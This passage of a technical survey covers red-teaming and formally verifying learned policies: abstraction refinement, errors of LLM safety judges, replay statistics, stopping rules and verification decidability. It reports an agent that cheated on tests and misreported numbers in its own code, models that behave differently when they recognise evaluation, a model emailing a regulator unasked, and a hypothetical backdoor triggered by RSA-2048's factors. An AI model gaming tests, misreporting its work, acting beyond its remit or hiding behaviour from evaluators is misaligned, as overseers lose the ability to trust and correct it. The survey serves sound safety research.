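Jodat and colleagues could not tell whether the other nine autopilot rules describe invalid tests or real faults. The data alone cannot show which, because a region where every test fails looks the same in both cases. A tester who excludes such a region without checking it may make every later search miss a serious fault.

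Neither system was a learned policy, but the method only needs to run the system it tests, so it could also test a neural controller, as long as the inputs are numbers within fixed ranges. For agents that work with text, testers still rely on people to recognize unrealistic scenarios. ToolEmu's human reviewers, for example, accepted as real 68.8% of the failures it found.

### How often automatic judges are wrong

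Testers can measure an autopilot's altitude, but judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful takes interpretation, and they usually leave that to another language model. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), *SARSteer* (2025) and *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compare such models' judgments with human labels. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in these papers.

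| Paper | Decisions | Harmful according to people | Judge's alarms that were correct | Harmful cases the judge caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | 270 | 72% | 94% | 87% |
| *SARSteer* | 500 | 37% | 81% | 98% |
| *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* | 5,000 | 2.9% | 23% | 48% |

As a policy becomes safer, a larger share of a judge's alarms are false, even if the judge stays the same. The judge in *SARSteer* flagged 43 of 314 harmless responses, or 14%. If it kept the same error rates on 1,000 responses of which only 29 were harmful, the proportion in the last row, it would flag nearly all of the 29 but also about 133 harmless ones. Only 18% of its alarms would be correct.

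Overall accuracy hides this problem. The judge in the last row was right about harm in almost 94% of its decisions, but a judge that called everything harmless would have been right in 97%.

The mistakes follow patterns. All 43 false alarms in *SARSteer* were refusals that also explained the danger or suggested a safe alternative. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, particular words triggered 143 of the 233 false alarms, and 63 of the 76 misses involved harmful content presented as education or explanation. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit content such as violence.

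Searching for failures makes judge error worse, because it collects responses that the judge wrongly flags as harmful along with those that really are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested four judges on 6,642 responses from attacks on four open models. Another judge had already flagged every response as harmful, and people then labelled them all. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the four judges did little better on average than a coin toss. One of the attacks tries many variations of a prompt and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks by the judge's count, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

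The first judge had already filtered out the easy harmless responses, so these results do not mean that judges are useless in general. But a red team that asks a second judge to review flagged responses is in the same position, because the first judge has already removed the easy cases.

### Getting a second opinion

An audit of Claude and GPT models against their developers' written principles included a second review of this kind. The audit used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario and plays both the user and the tools for the model under test. A judge scored each transcript on 38 scales. If certain scores reached a threshold, several copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, each read the transcript and the principles and called the violation confirmed, borderline or false. The reviewers then had to choose yes or no on the borderline cases in another round. The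 researcher also read some transcripts below the threshold to check for violations the judge had missed.

The judge and the reviewers were all Claude models, so they may share blind spots. *A Coin Flip for Safety* supports this concern, reporting that the accuracy of three judges fell from 51–59% to 17–30% on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. The reviewers in the Petri audit also read the transcripts without running the tested model again, so they could correct a wrong verdict but could not find out how often the model would repeat the behaviour.

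A second check is more likely to catch what the first missed if it is of a different type. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers inserted faults into clinical agents' runs. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% of the faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent had skipped a laboratory check. A program with fixed rules caught 71%, a majority vote of language-model judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%.

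If a red team accepts an alarm from either of two checks, it catches more failures but also gets the false alarms of both. Requiring both checks to agree makes more sense for confirming a failure that a search has already found.

Human reviewers can also dismiss real failures. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice describes suspecting a bug in a grader after skimming runs it had marked as cheating, because the agent's explanations sounded honest. But the agent had misreported the numbers in its own code. Reviewers therefore have to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote about it.

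### How many clean replays are enough

Even with a perfect judge, replaying a candidate failure may not settle the matter if the policy or its environment is partly random. Suppose the failure occurs with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance that n replays in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that n clean replays leave plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

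(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 20 replays, 0.05^(1/20) is about 0.861, so p is about 0.139. Twenty clean replays therefore show only that the failure rate is below about 14%. Solving the same equation for n gives the number of replays needed to exclude a given rate:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For a rate of 1%, this is 2.996 / 0.01005, or about 298.1, so it takes 299 clean replays.

| Clean replays | Failure rate they exclude at 95% confidence |
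|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When a policy is stochastic, no number of clean replays can prove that a candidate failure never happens. "Spurious" must therefore mean "rarer than a stated rate", and a report should give both the rate and the confidence. The appropriate rate depends on how often the situation arises and how much harm the failure does, but ruling out a low rate can take a long time. If a robot needs five minutes per trial, 299 replays of a single candidate take about 25 hours.

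The 95% applies to each candidate separately. If a red team has 100 candidates that each fail 1% of the time, about five of them will pass 299 replays without a failure. The statistical test that Wang, Sun and colleagues used can save runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear, but the tester must also choose rates in advance.

Judge error changes the calculation in both directions. If the judge catches only 48% of failures, as in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, then 299 replays without an alarm rule out only failure rates above about 2.1%, instead of those above 1%. If it flags 14% of harmless responses, as in *SARSteer*, then 20 replays of a harmless candidate have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. That figure assumes the judge's mistakes are independent, which they probably aren't on similar responses. Still, a person should read any replay the judge flags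 before the failure counts as confirmed.

### Failures that the test never shows

To find missed failures, a tester has to examine runs that passed. In the clinical study, the program with fixed rules flagged nine of 587 unmodified runs that the benchmark's grader had accepted. In each, the agent had correctly placed no order but had not retrieved the laboratory result needed to justify that decision.

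Language models can also cause missed failures by recognizing that they are being tested and behaving better than they would with real users. Running the real model is then no longer a complete check, because the test setting is itself an abstraction of the conditions in which people will use the model, and some failures that occur in those conditions don't appear in the test.

Recent models often recognize tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activations of any of the six models studied. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model recognizes tests at a significant rate and does not always mention it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to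 recognize the test.

There is less agreement about how much recognizing a test changes a model's behaviour. In a small experiment that peralice calls very tentative, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when it was told, in one added sentence, that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring its behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic reports how often its newest models recognize tests but offers little or no estimate of how this affects what they do.

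Models can also do worse in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found this in all six models they compared in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A model that misunderstands a test can therefore produce spurious failures, so a red team cannot assume that the real failure rate is higher than the measured one.

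Making the tests more realistic should reduce both errors. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) does this with Petri by drafting several versions of what the simulated user or tool will send at each step. A copy of the tested model criticizes the drafts and picks the one that looks most like real use.

The more realistic audits showed that the original ones had missed some failures and exaggerated others. GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, but did so less when the scenario no longer pushed it towards them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused harmful requests when the original audits stated the harm openly, but went along with them when they were hidden in routine work. The improved audits were still far from convincing. When Sonnet 4.6 had to choose the more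 realistic of two transcripts, it picked the audit over a real conversation in only 26% of cases, up from 10%. The figure would be about 50% if it could not tell them apart.

Another approach starts from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes a method that removes identifying details from recent deployment conversations and uses them to simulate how a new model would behave. Such a test contains fewer signs of being artificial, but it can only cover situations that users have already created.

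### What to do with a false alarm

The easiest response to a spurious failure is to discard it. This is reasonable when the search draws new cases at random, since the same false alarm will rarely recur. It works badly when the search looks for the highest score, because the same error in the surrogate or the judge will keep leading the search back to the same place.

Refinement prevents this, but the tester first has to find out which part was wrong. If the simulator was wrong, the tester has to correct it. If the input was invalid, a rule like those of Jodat and colleagues can exclude every input of the same kind. If the judge was wrong, the tester can change its instructions, which should help when many mistakes share a cause, like the 43 misread refusals in *SARSteer*.

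Each of these corrections can hide real failures. A judge corrected to stop flagging explanations that follow a refusal may also miss more harmful content presented as education, which already accounted for most of the misses in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. CEGAR avoids this problem because splitting a group never removes a real behaviour from the abstraction. Corrections to a judge, a surrogate or the range of inputs lack this guarantee, so the tester should rerun known real failures after each one to check that the method still detects them.

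The remaining option is to keep the false alarm as a warning. Jodat and colleagues point out that an operator's mistake or a faulty sensor can still give a system invalid inputs, so their rules also show where the system needs safeguards. A failure may also be spurious only because of a detail that developers later change, such as the lack of a filter for impossible actions in Vinzent and Hoffmann's two 8-puzzle policies.

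Keeping every false alarm would soon leave too many cases to rerun. The most useful ones to keep are those that depend on the policy's choices, because retraining can change those choices, whereas a path that breaks the laws of physics will stay impossible. The tester can record why each one was spurious and replay it when that reason may no longer hold. In the battery example, the path "right, right" was spurious only because the policy turned left in cell 6 with 7 units of charge. If a retrained policy moves right in that state, a single replay will show that the path now leads onto the stairs.

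## When the loop stops and what stopping shows

The program searches again after every refinement, but the loop eventually stops if the system is finite. The termination proofs for neural planning policies use the same short argument.

### Counting the splits

Suppose the system has N states. The abstraction sorts them into non-empty groups, so there are at most N groups. Each refinement separates two states that shared a group and never puts separated states back together, so it adds at least one group. Starting from a single group, the program can therefore refine at most N − 1 times before every state is in its own group.

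It remains to show that the program can always split a group after a false alarm, and that it reaches a verdict once nothing is left to split. Clarke and colleagues show that the group where a spurious path breaks always contains both a dead-end state and a bad state. No state is both, so the program can always separate the two. Once each group holds a single state, every abstract move is a real move between two particular states. Every abstract path is then a real run, so the next search finds either a genuine failure or no failure.

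The corridor near the stairs has eight cells that start in three groups, so the loop can make at most five refinements. It needed one, or three when it always took the shortest path.

Each round also has to end. Following a finite path always ends, but a candidate can also go on forever, like the abstract traffic light that stays on "go". Clarke and colleagues prove that the program needs to follow such a cycle only a limited number of times. If the smallest group on the cycle has m states, m + 1 times is enough, because a run that passes through that group m + 1 times must visit one of its states twice, and can then repeat the stretch between those two visits forever. "Go" contains green and yellow, so the program checks whether the real light can stay in "go" for three visits in a row, and it can't, because it returns to red after two.

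### The proofs for neural policies

The refinement loop for planning policies tests only one concrete run per candidate, so it is less obvious that each round makes progress, but Vinzent and colleagues proved in 2023 that it does. For every step of an abstract path, the solver has found a real move as a witness, but one move may end in a different state from the one where the next begins, even though both states are in the same group. After a refinement, the new predicates separate either such a pair of states or the starting state of the tested run from that of the witness moves. In the battery example, the predicate b > 3 separates such a pair, (6, 7) and (6, 3).

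Even a round in which the program treats a real failure as spurious uses up one of the finitely many splits.

Vinzent and colleagues use the same count for the 2026 probabilistic version, and the cut-off for unlikely paths ensures that each round ends.

Both proofs depend on the fixed limits of the integer variables, which keep the number of states finite. The 2026 paper leaves continuous variables to future work.

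The limit of N − 1 is almost useless for predicting running time. The 8-puzzle has 9! = 362,880 arrangements of its tiles, but its two safety proofs took 66 and 72 rounds. Analysis of one policy for stacking eight blocks used up its 12 hours in four rounds.

### Merged networks end at the original

The loop that merges neurons stops because the network has finitely many neurons and each refinement takes at least one of them out of a merged group. This holds even though the inputs are real numbers and there are infinitely many of them. An ACAS Xu network has at most 1,200 hidden neurons after the copying step, so fewer than 1,200 refinements restore the original function.

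After that, no more false alarms can occur, but the solver must solve the full NP-complete problem that merging was meant to avoid. Schilling and Zimmermann (2024), in *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, credit the proof of NP-completeness to Katz and colleagues and note that Sälzer and Lange later repaired parts of it.

Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that the problem remains NP-complete even when no layer has more than four neurons, the width that full merging can achieve. But their hard cases need many layers. Six layers of four neurons contain 24 ReLUs, which can be active or inactive in at most 2^24 combinations, or about 17 million. Each combination leaves only linear constraints, which a computer can solve quickly. The original network's 300 hidden neurons allow 2^300 combinations. A solver can skip most of them in practice,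 but it is not guaranteed to.

### A finite number of prompts

The counting argument even applies to a language model, as long as prompts have a maximum length. A prompt consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long is

50,000^100 ≈ 10^470.

The loop is guaranteed to stop after at most 10^470 refinements, but this guarantee is useless in practice. A computer that had tested a billion prompts per second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27 prompts.

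The loop might still stop after a modest number of rounds, because one new predicate can split every group at once. In principle, 1,561 well-chosen true-or-false predicates would put each of these prompts in its own group, since 2^1,561 is larger than 50,000^100. But the search would then have to handle all those groups, and in the planning experiments it already struggled beyond about 80 predicates. The loop can succeed on a system of this size only if a small set of predicates is enough to answer the question, and the counting argument gives no reason to expect that.

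### Halving forever

With real-valued variables, even the useless guarantee no longer holds. Suppose a system has one variable x, which starts at 1 and halves at every step, and the only unsafe state is x = 0. The system is safe because half of a positive number is positive.

Suppose the abstraction uses closed intervals and refines them by cutting at the midpoint. It begins with [0, 1], which contains both the starting state, 1, and the unsafe state, 0, so the search reports a failure. The failure is spurious, so the program cuts the interval into [0, 1/2] and [1/2, 1]. The system moves from 1 to 1/2, which lies in the left interval, and that interval still contains 0. The next cut produces [0, 1/4], which the system enters after two steps. After n cuts the leftmost interval is [0, 1/2ⁿ], which the system enters after n steps. Because this interval always contains 0, the search reports a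 failure no matter how many cuts the program makes.

The single predicate x > 0 ends the loop at once by putting the positive numbers in one group and 0 in another. The system starts in the first group and never moves to the second, because halving a positive number never gives 0. Whether the loop stops therefore depends on what kind of groups the refinement can form. A tester who watches only the number of rounds cannot tell whether the loop will keep splitting groups forever or complete a proof after a few more rounds.

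According to Carnegie Mellon University lecture slides on program analysis, abstraction refinement for general programs can rule out impossible paths and remain sound, but it is no longer guaranteed to terminate.

The proof with x > 0 assumes exact real numbers. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, a program that keeps halving 1 reaches exactly 0 on step 1,075, because the result is too small to store. The program is therefore unsafe even though its mathematical description is safe. Anyone who uses real numbers to prove a neural controller safe should check whether rounding can similarly break the proof.

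### What no program can decide

In the halving example, a better predicate was available. For some systems, no choice of predicates or solver is enough to guarantee an answer. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every case of it correctly in a finite time. Schilling and Zimmermann and Bournez and colleagues prove this for networks that run in a loop. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a proof for recurrent networks. The exact assumptions matter:

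| Question | Assumptions | Answer | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a controller steer its environment into a target set? | ReLU network with integer weights, three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers; one starting state; the environment only hands the output back as the next state; no limit on steps | Undecidable | Schilling and Zimmermann |
| Can repeated use of one network lead into a target region? | ReLU network with rational weights and four neurons per layer; all values between 0 and 1; no limit on steps | Undecidable | Bournez and colleagues |
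| The same, within T steps | As above, with T written in binary | NEXP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| The same, within T steps | As above, with T written as T tally marks | NP-complete | Bournez and colleagues |
| Does a recurrent network accept any string at all? | ReLU memory, sigmoid output with a threshold of 1/2, rational weights, a finite alphabet, strings of any length | Undecidable | Bollig |

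Schilling and Zimmermann's proof uses a two-counter machine, a very simple program with numbered lines and two counters that hold whole numbers of any size. A line can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such machine, whether it ever reaches its last line. They build a network that takes the current line and the two counters as inputs and outputs their values after one instruction. If the last line counts as unsafe, an algorithm that could always decide safety would also decide whether the machine reaches that line, which is impossible.

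Here the counters must be able to grow without limit, but a real controller's variables cannot. Bournez and colleagues show that keeping every value between 0 and 1 does not by itself make the question decidable, because a single number can store an unlimited memory in its digits. They write each stored 0 as the digit 1 and each stored 1 as the digit 3 in base 4, so the memory 0, 1, 1 becomes 0.133. Reading the next digit means multiplying by 4, which also multiplies any rounding error by 4, so the construction needs exact arithmetic. A 64-bit number has room for only about 26 such digits, so on an ordinary computer the system has finitely many states and the question is decidable in principle.

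Limiting the number of steps to T also makes the problem decidable, but its difficulty depends on how T is written, because that determines how large T can be in a description of a given length. If T is written in tally marks, a limit of 1,000 steps takes 1,000 marks, and the difficulty stays at the level of a single pass through a network. If T is written in binary, ten more digits multiply the number of steps by about a thousand, and the problem becomes NEXP-complete, which is provably harder than anything in NP.

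Undecidability is less of an obstacle to red-teaming than to proof. If a controller can fail from a given starting state, running it long enough will show the failure. Schilling and Zimmermann extend this to whole sets of starting states when automata can describe the environment, as they can for some models of adaptive cruise control. A long enough search will find any failure that exists, but there is no method that always stops when there is none.

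The difficult networks in these results were built to imitate a computer, and none of the results shows that a particular trained controller is impossible to verify. Bournez and colleagues suspect that networks that never move two states further apart avoid the hardest cases, but they have not proved it. Their results do not cover attention, the central component of language models.

For networks with smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, even a single pass raises open questions. Bollig shows that deciding general statements about networks that mix certain activation functions, including sigmoid and tanh, is equivalent to Alfred Tarski's problem about the exponential function, which Bollig describes as unresolved. *Verisig* (2018) shows that the narrower question of which outputs a network can produce is decidable for one hidden layer, and for deeper networks if Schanuel's conjecture,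 an unproved statement in number theory, is true. Allowing a small tolerance avoids this obstacle. Bournez and colleagues prove that the tolerant version is NP-complete for the common smooth functions in networks with up to six neurons per layer.

### Testing a black box up to a limit

Tests cannot rule out a flaw that appears only after more inputs than any test contains, but they can be conclusive if the tester assumes a limit on the system's number of states. Suppose the learned model has n states and the real system has at most k more. The tester knows a sequence of inputs that leads to each of the n states. Any other state is at most k inputs away from one of these, because the shortest route to it enters a new state at every step. The tester can thus reach every state by going to each known state and trying every sequence of up to k inputs from there. One more input then tests each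 move out of the states reached, and a few more identify where the move led.

The parcel robot shows how many tests this requires. Its model has three states, but the robot takes a third parcel on the thirteenth offer in a row, a flaw that random testing would almost certainly miss. A system with this flaw can have as few as 13 states, ten more than the model. With two possible inputs, there are 2^11 = 2,048 sequences of 11 inputs from each known state, or 6,144 from all three. One of them includes the thirteenth offer. If the tester is right that the robot has at most 13 states, a few thousand tests are certain to find the flaw.

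This works only because the robot has two inputs. With 200 inputs, each state would have about 2 × 10^25 continuations of length 11. Pellen and colleagues, whose benchmarks have up to 200 inputs, say such complete test methods are feasible on these only for k up to 2. They suspect that many of the real systems have states further away than that.

They also consider it unrealistic in most applications to assume a known limit on the number of states. In their experiments on the large industrial controllers, they allowed a million test sequences for each comparison between model and system. They chose this number by trying out how many they could feasibly run, and they call any such cap "ultimately arbitrary". The problem is much worse for a language-model agent, because its next action can depend on everything in its context, so the only limit on the number of states that a tester could defend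 would be a number like 10^470.

### What an empty search supports

Most red-teaming of learned policies ends because the budget has run out. If the search has found nothing by then, the number of attempts alone puts a limit on the failure rate in deployment only if the situations were drawn independently and as they occur in deployment. In that case, the formula (1 − p)ⁿ from the discussion of repeated runs applies, and if n situations contain no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

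A search chooses each new input based on the results of earlier ones, so its attempts are not a random sample. Suppose 2% of users' questions concern tax law and a chatbot fails on all of them, but the search has settled on medical questions because the first few scored highest. It could make 10,000 attempts without finding a failure. Treating those attempts as a random sample would put the failure rate below 0.03%, when it is actually 2%. A random sample of 150 users' questions would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure.

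A search that finds no failures is still evidence that the policy lacks the type of failure the method usually finds. The evidence is stronger if the method has a good record, for example if it found the known failures of an earlier version of the policy. Such a search can also provide more evidence about extremely rare failures than a random sample, which would miss them at any practical size.

If testers repair the policy until it passes the same 3,000 randomly sampled situations, the last clean result no longer supports a limit of 0.1%, because the sample guided the repairs. Drawing a fresh sample for each check avoids this, but the more checks there are, the more likely a flawed policy is to pass one by chance. To allow for this, the stopping formula of Khmelnitsky and colleagues for recurrent networks adds about 1,386 sequences to each successive check, with their settings.

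### A proposed stopping rule

A search and a random sample provide different information, so a red team could plan for both from the start. The following rule is a proposal, not an established standard.

1. Fix the search budget in advance, as a number of runs of the real system. Try the search on an older version of the policy with known failures and note how many it finds.
2. Draw a separate random sample from deployment, or from the closest record of it, and keep it away from the search. Choose its size from the failure rate that would be acceptable.
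3. Search until the budget is used up. Repair the policy if necessary, rerun the failures found so far, and then make no more changes.
4. Run the final policy on the sample once.
5. Report the two results side by side, without combining them into one number.

A report might state that 50,000 search runs found four failures, all since repaired, and that the final policy then handled 2,995 random conversations from October without a failure. The October result implies, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate for similar conversations is below 0.1%. If one of the 2,995 had failed, that limit would be about 0.16%, and testers who repaired the failure would need a new sample to claim a lower rate.

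The rule cannot show that a policy is safe. A service with a million conversations a day could have almost 1,000 failures a day and still be below the 0.1% limit. The sample also represents past users, not attackers looking for weaknesses, so between the sample and the search, only the search provides evidence about deliberate misuse.

Running the sample can take months if the system is slow. At 84 minutes per run, testing the satellite model on 2,995 random situations would take about 175 days. A sample of 59 would take three and a half days, but it would rule out only failure rates of 5% or more.

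## Choosing the abstraction for a learned system

In the halving example, the loop ran forever with one kind of group and finished at once with another. With a learned policy, the tester must decide which part of the system to simplify before choosing groups. Three tests help to compare the options: whether the abstraction keeps every real behaviour, whether a false alarm shows where to refine it, and whether it can be computed for a system of that size.

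| What is simplified | Keeps every real behaviour? | Does a false alarm show where to refine? | Size of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network, by merging neurons | Yes, for a single decision | Roughly, by ranking the merged neurons | Small networks, such as ACAS Xu with 300 hidden neurons |
| The states, by predicates | Yes, given an exact description of the environment | Yes, at the step where the path broke, but the cut is partly a guess | Two hidden layers of up to 64 neurons |
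| The behaviour, by learning an automaton or Markov chain | No | Yes in black-box checking; ATLAS and ProbGuard have no such step | Any network, if the list of inputs is short |
| The environment, by generated video or emulated tools | No | Sometimes, after a comparison with a real trial | Any policy that a tester can run |
| The inputs, by categories of queries | No | No, because the error is usually in the judge | Any policy that a tester can run |

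Only the methods in the first two rows can support a proof, and only in those rows does the computation needed depend on the size of the network. The second row also requires an exact description of the environment, and *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls it unrealistic in most cases to assume that a discrete model can represent a robot's environment faithfully. The other three options run the policy unchanged, so they work with the largest models, but they can miss failures.

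### Why networks supply no predicates

Programmers write conditions that affect what a program does next, so its code contains many useful predicates. SLAM could take x > 0 directly from the driver code. A network's only explicit conditions are in its ReLUs, each of which tests whether a weighted sum is positive. Together these conditions determine the action, but a policy with two layers of 64 neurons has 128 of them, and few mean anything alone. The boundary between states where the policy brakes and states where it doesn't can consist of very many flat pieces joined at angles.

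Vinzent and colleagues approximate this boundary with predicates that compare one variable with a constant, because solvers handle these easily. Such predicates fit a diagonal boundary badly. Suppose a car's policy brakes whenever its speed v exceeds its distance d from the car ahead, and both are whole numbers from 0 to 9. The single predicate v > d describes this exactly. With constants, an exact description needs v ≥ 4 to separate v = 3, d = 3, where the car does not brake, from v = 4, d = 3, where it does. It also needs d ≥ 4 to separate v = 4, d = 3 from v = 4, d = 4, where the car does not brake. The same happens at every step along the diagonal, so the description takes nine predicates for each variable, and these put each of the 100 states in its own group.

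A proof may need only part of the boundary. In the battery example, b > 3 and b > 4 were enough to remove a false alarm. But the program cannot determine in advance which part matters, and a spurious path provides only one state on each side of the boundary.

### Too few predicates and too many

In 2022 experiments, Vinzent and colleagues measured how the time to build the abstraction depends on the number of predicates, using sets they had designed by hand. The time was lowest with a moderate number of predicates. With far fewer or far more, the program often could not finish.

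Using few predicates produces large groups of states, which make each solver call hard. For example, a neuron might pass on x − 5 only when this is positive. If a group contains every x from 0 to 9, the solver has to consider the neuron both on and off, whereas the neuron is always on if the group contains only x ≥ 6. Smaller groups determine whether more neurons are on or off before the solver runs, which helps most with large networks. They can also show that the policy never enters some parts of the state space, so the program can leave those parts out.

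Beyond the middle of the range, the number of groups becomes the problem. Each new predicate can double that number, so the running time grows exponentially even though each solver call is easy.

The refinement loop starts with no predicates, so the hardest solver calls come in its first rounds. This probably explains why some of the undecided policies had so few predicates when time ran out. The loop also never removes a predicate, so every poorly chosen one adds work to later rounds. Reusing earlier results avoids some repeated work, because if the solver has shown that no move leads from one group to another, then no move leads from any part of the first to any part of the second. This reuse saved time on 17 of the 20 policies that the loop settled. The saving was often small, but for one four-block policy it cut the time from 5,041 seconds to 604.

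A tester who understands the task might save more effort by supplying a few good predicates at the start. The alternatives are to find better cuts automatically or to change the policy so that simple cuts fit it.

### Splitting where the policy is undecided

*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) examines the policy directly to decide where to divide the states into groups. Its policies choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The states consist of real numbers, such as positions and speeds, and each group is a box or a slightly more complex shape.

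For each box B and action a, an optimizer calculates a lower limit L(B, a) and an upper limit U(B, a) on the probability that the policy picks a anywhere in the box. The spread of the box is

max over a of (U(B, a) − L(B, a)).

The program keeps splitting boxes until the spread of probabilities in each one is below a chosen threshold. Suppose the probability of accelerating ranges from 0.1 to 0.8 in one box. The spread is 0.7, so with a threshold of 0.5 the program splits the box, perhaps into one part where the probability is 0.1 to 0.45 and another where it is 0.4 to 0.8. To choose the cut, it samples the policy at 1,000 points and looks for the line that best separates high probabilities from low ones.

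A model checker then calculates the highest probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. The abstraction keeps every real behaviour, so the true probability cannot be higher. Bacci and Parker tested the method on a ball that a paddle must keep bouncing, a car that follows another, and a pole that the policy must balance. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons. With a three-hour limit, the method could typically analyse 20 steps for the ball, seven for the car and six for the pole.

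The results for the car show what a lower threshold costs:

| Threshold | Shape of the groups | Groups in the final model | Upper limit on failure probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Rectangles | 8,395 | 0.17 | 64 min |
| 0.5 | Octagons | 5,895 | 0.12 | 52 min |
| 0.5 | Shapes fitted to the policy | 6,178 | 0.16 | 48 min |
| 0.33 | Rectangles | 24,184 | 0.040 | 176 min |
| 0.33 | Octagons | 16,899 | 0.031 | 152 min |
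| 0.33 | Shapes fitted to the policy | 14,626 | 0.038 | 113 min |

The fitted shapes have sides that roughly follow the policy's decision boundary. In one part of the state space, 25 of them replaced 334 octagons or 450 rectangles. Over the whole task, they took the least time but gave slightly weaker limits than octagons. They did much worse with a shortcut that absorbs a new group into any earlier group that contains it, giving a limit of 0.47 at the lower threshold, compared with 0.078 for octagons. Bacci and Parker suspect that the fitted groups are so large that they eventually overlap the unsafe region.

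The ball had a similar problem with rectangles. When it could start with a wide range of speeds and the program used the shortcut, rectangles gave an upper limit of 0.63 on the probability of failure, although octagons proved that the ball never fails within 20 steps. The threshold was only 0.1, so the policy behaved almost uniformly within each rectangle, but some rectangles still extended into the unsafe region. False alarms would have shown which rectangles to split, but this method does not use them. It also keeps splitting boxes where the policy could choose either of two safe actions.

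### Training the policy on the boxes

Trainify, a training program from 2022, avoids the search for the decision boundary by giving the policy boxes instead of individual states. The network receives the lower and upper limits of the box that contains the current state. It therefore chooses the same action for every state in a box, and its decision can change only at a box's edge.

1. The program divides the continuous state space into coarse boxes and trains a network on them.
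2. It builds a finite model. For each box, it runs the network once to get the action and uses the equations of motion to calculate which boxes this action can lead to.
3. A model checker searches the model for violations of the required properties. If there are none, training ends.
4. Otherwise, the program splits the boxes in which a property fails and continues training on the finer boxes.

One task is to drive a car up a hill. If the car fails to reach the top from a box with positions 0 to 0.2 and speeds 0 to 0.02, the program cuts the box at position 0.1. It leaves the speed range whole because the property involves only the position. Cutting every variable's range in half would produce 2ⁿ boxes for n variables.

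The loop does not replay counterexamples, so the program splits the box even when a counterexample is spurious. This can happen because the model overestimates where an action can lead. Splitting on a spurious counterexample can add rounds of training, but it cannot make the final proof wrong. The size of the network hardly affects the proof, because the model checker needs only one action per box.

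The six test tasks were the car on the hill, a swinging pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, two standard nonlinear control problems called B1 and B2, and a cart attached to a spring. All the policies trained this way satisfied their required properties. When policies were trained on the same tasks by ordinary methods, the verifier Verisig 2.0 could confirm only 8 of 16 cases. This was partly because Verisig did not support several of the properties, but simulations also found real violations in some of the ordinary policies. The new policies earned more reward than the ordinary ones in four of ten comparisons, the same in four and less in two.

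A red team usually has to test a policy that someone else has already trained, which Trainify cannot do. Its second step does not apply to an ordinary policy, which may take different actions within one box, and retraining that policy would produce a proof about a different one. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) also distinguishes training a policy so that a verifier can handle it from analysing one with fixed weights. A developer could use Trainify before release, but only for systems with known equations and few variables, because each added variable multiplies the number of boxes.

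### Searching the network's activations

For a finished language model, a tester can search the activations, the numbers that neurons pass on during a computation. This approach is meant for dangerous inputs that are practically impossible to write. Evan Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) imagines a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody had factored. No tester could produce that input, but the model might receive it after someone published the factors.

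Paul Christiano had proposed letting the adversary describe such a situation instead of constructing it. Hubinger treats each description as a predicate α on inputs x and approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment by

max over α of P(α(x)) × P(unacceptable behaviour | α(x)).

This resembles the calculation for query categories, which multiplies a category's share of the traffic by its failure rate. The product is the probability that the description fits and the model misbehaves, so it cannot exceed the true failure probability. It can be much too low if failures have many unrelated causes. The second factor is also hard to estimate when nobody can produce an input that fits the description, and Hubinger's proposal depends on good tools for inspecting the model.

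Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposed a more concrete version, in which an adversary changes the activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested this approach on models with up to 7 billion parameters. They divide the network into a first part f, which turns the input into activations, and a second part g, which turns the activations into the output. For an input x with the desired output y, the adversary looks for the change δ that does the most damage:

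max over δ of loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), where the size of δ is at most ε.

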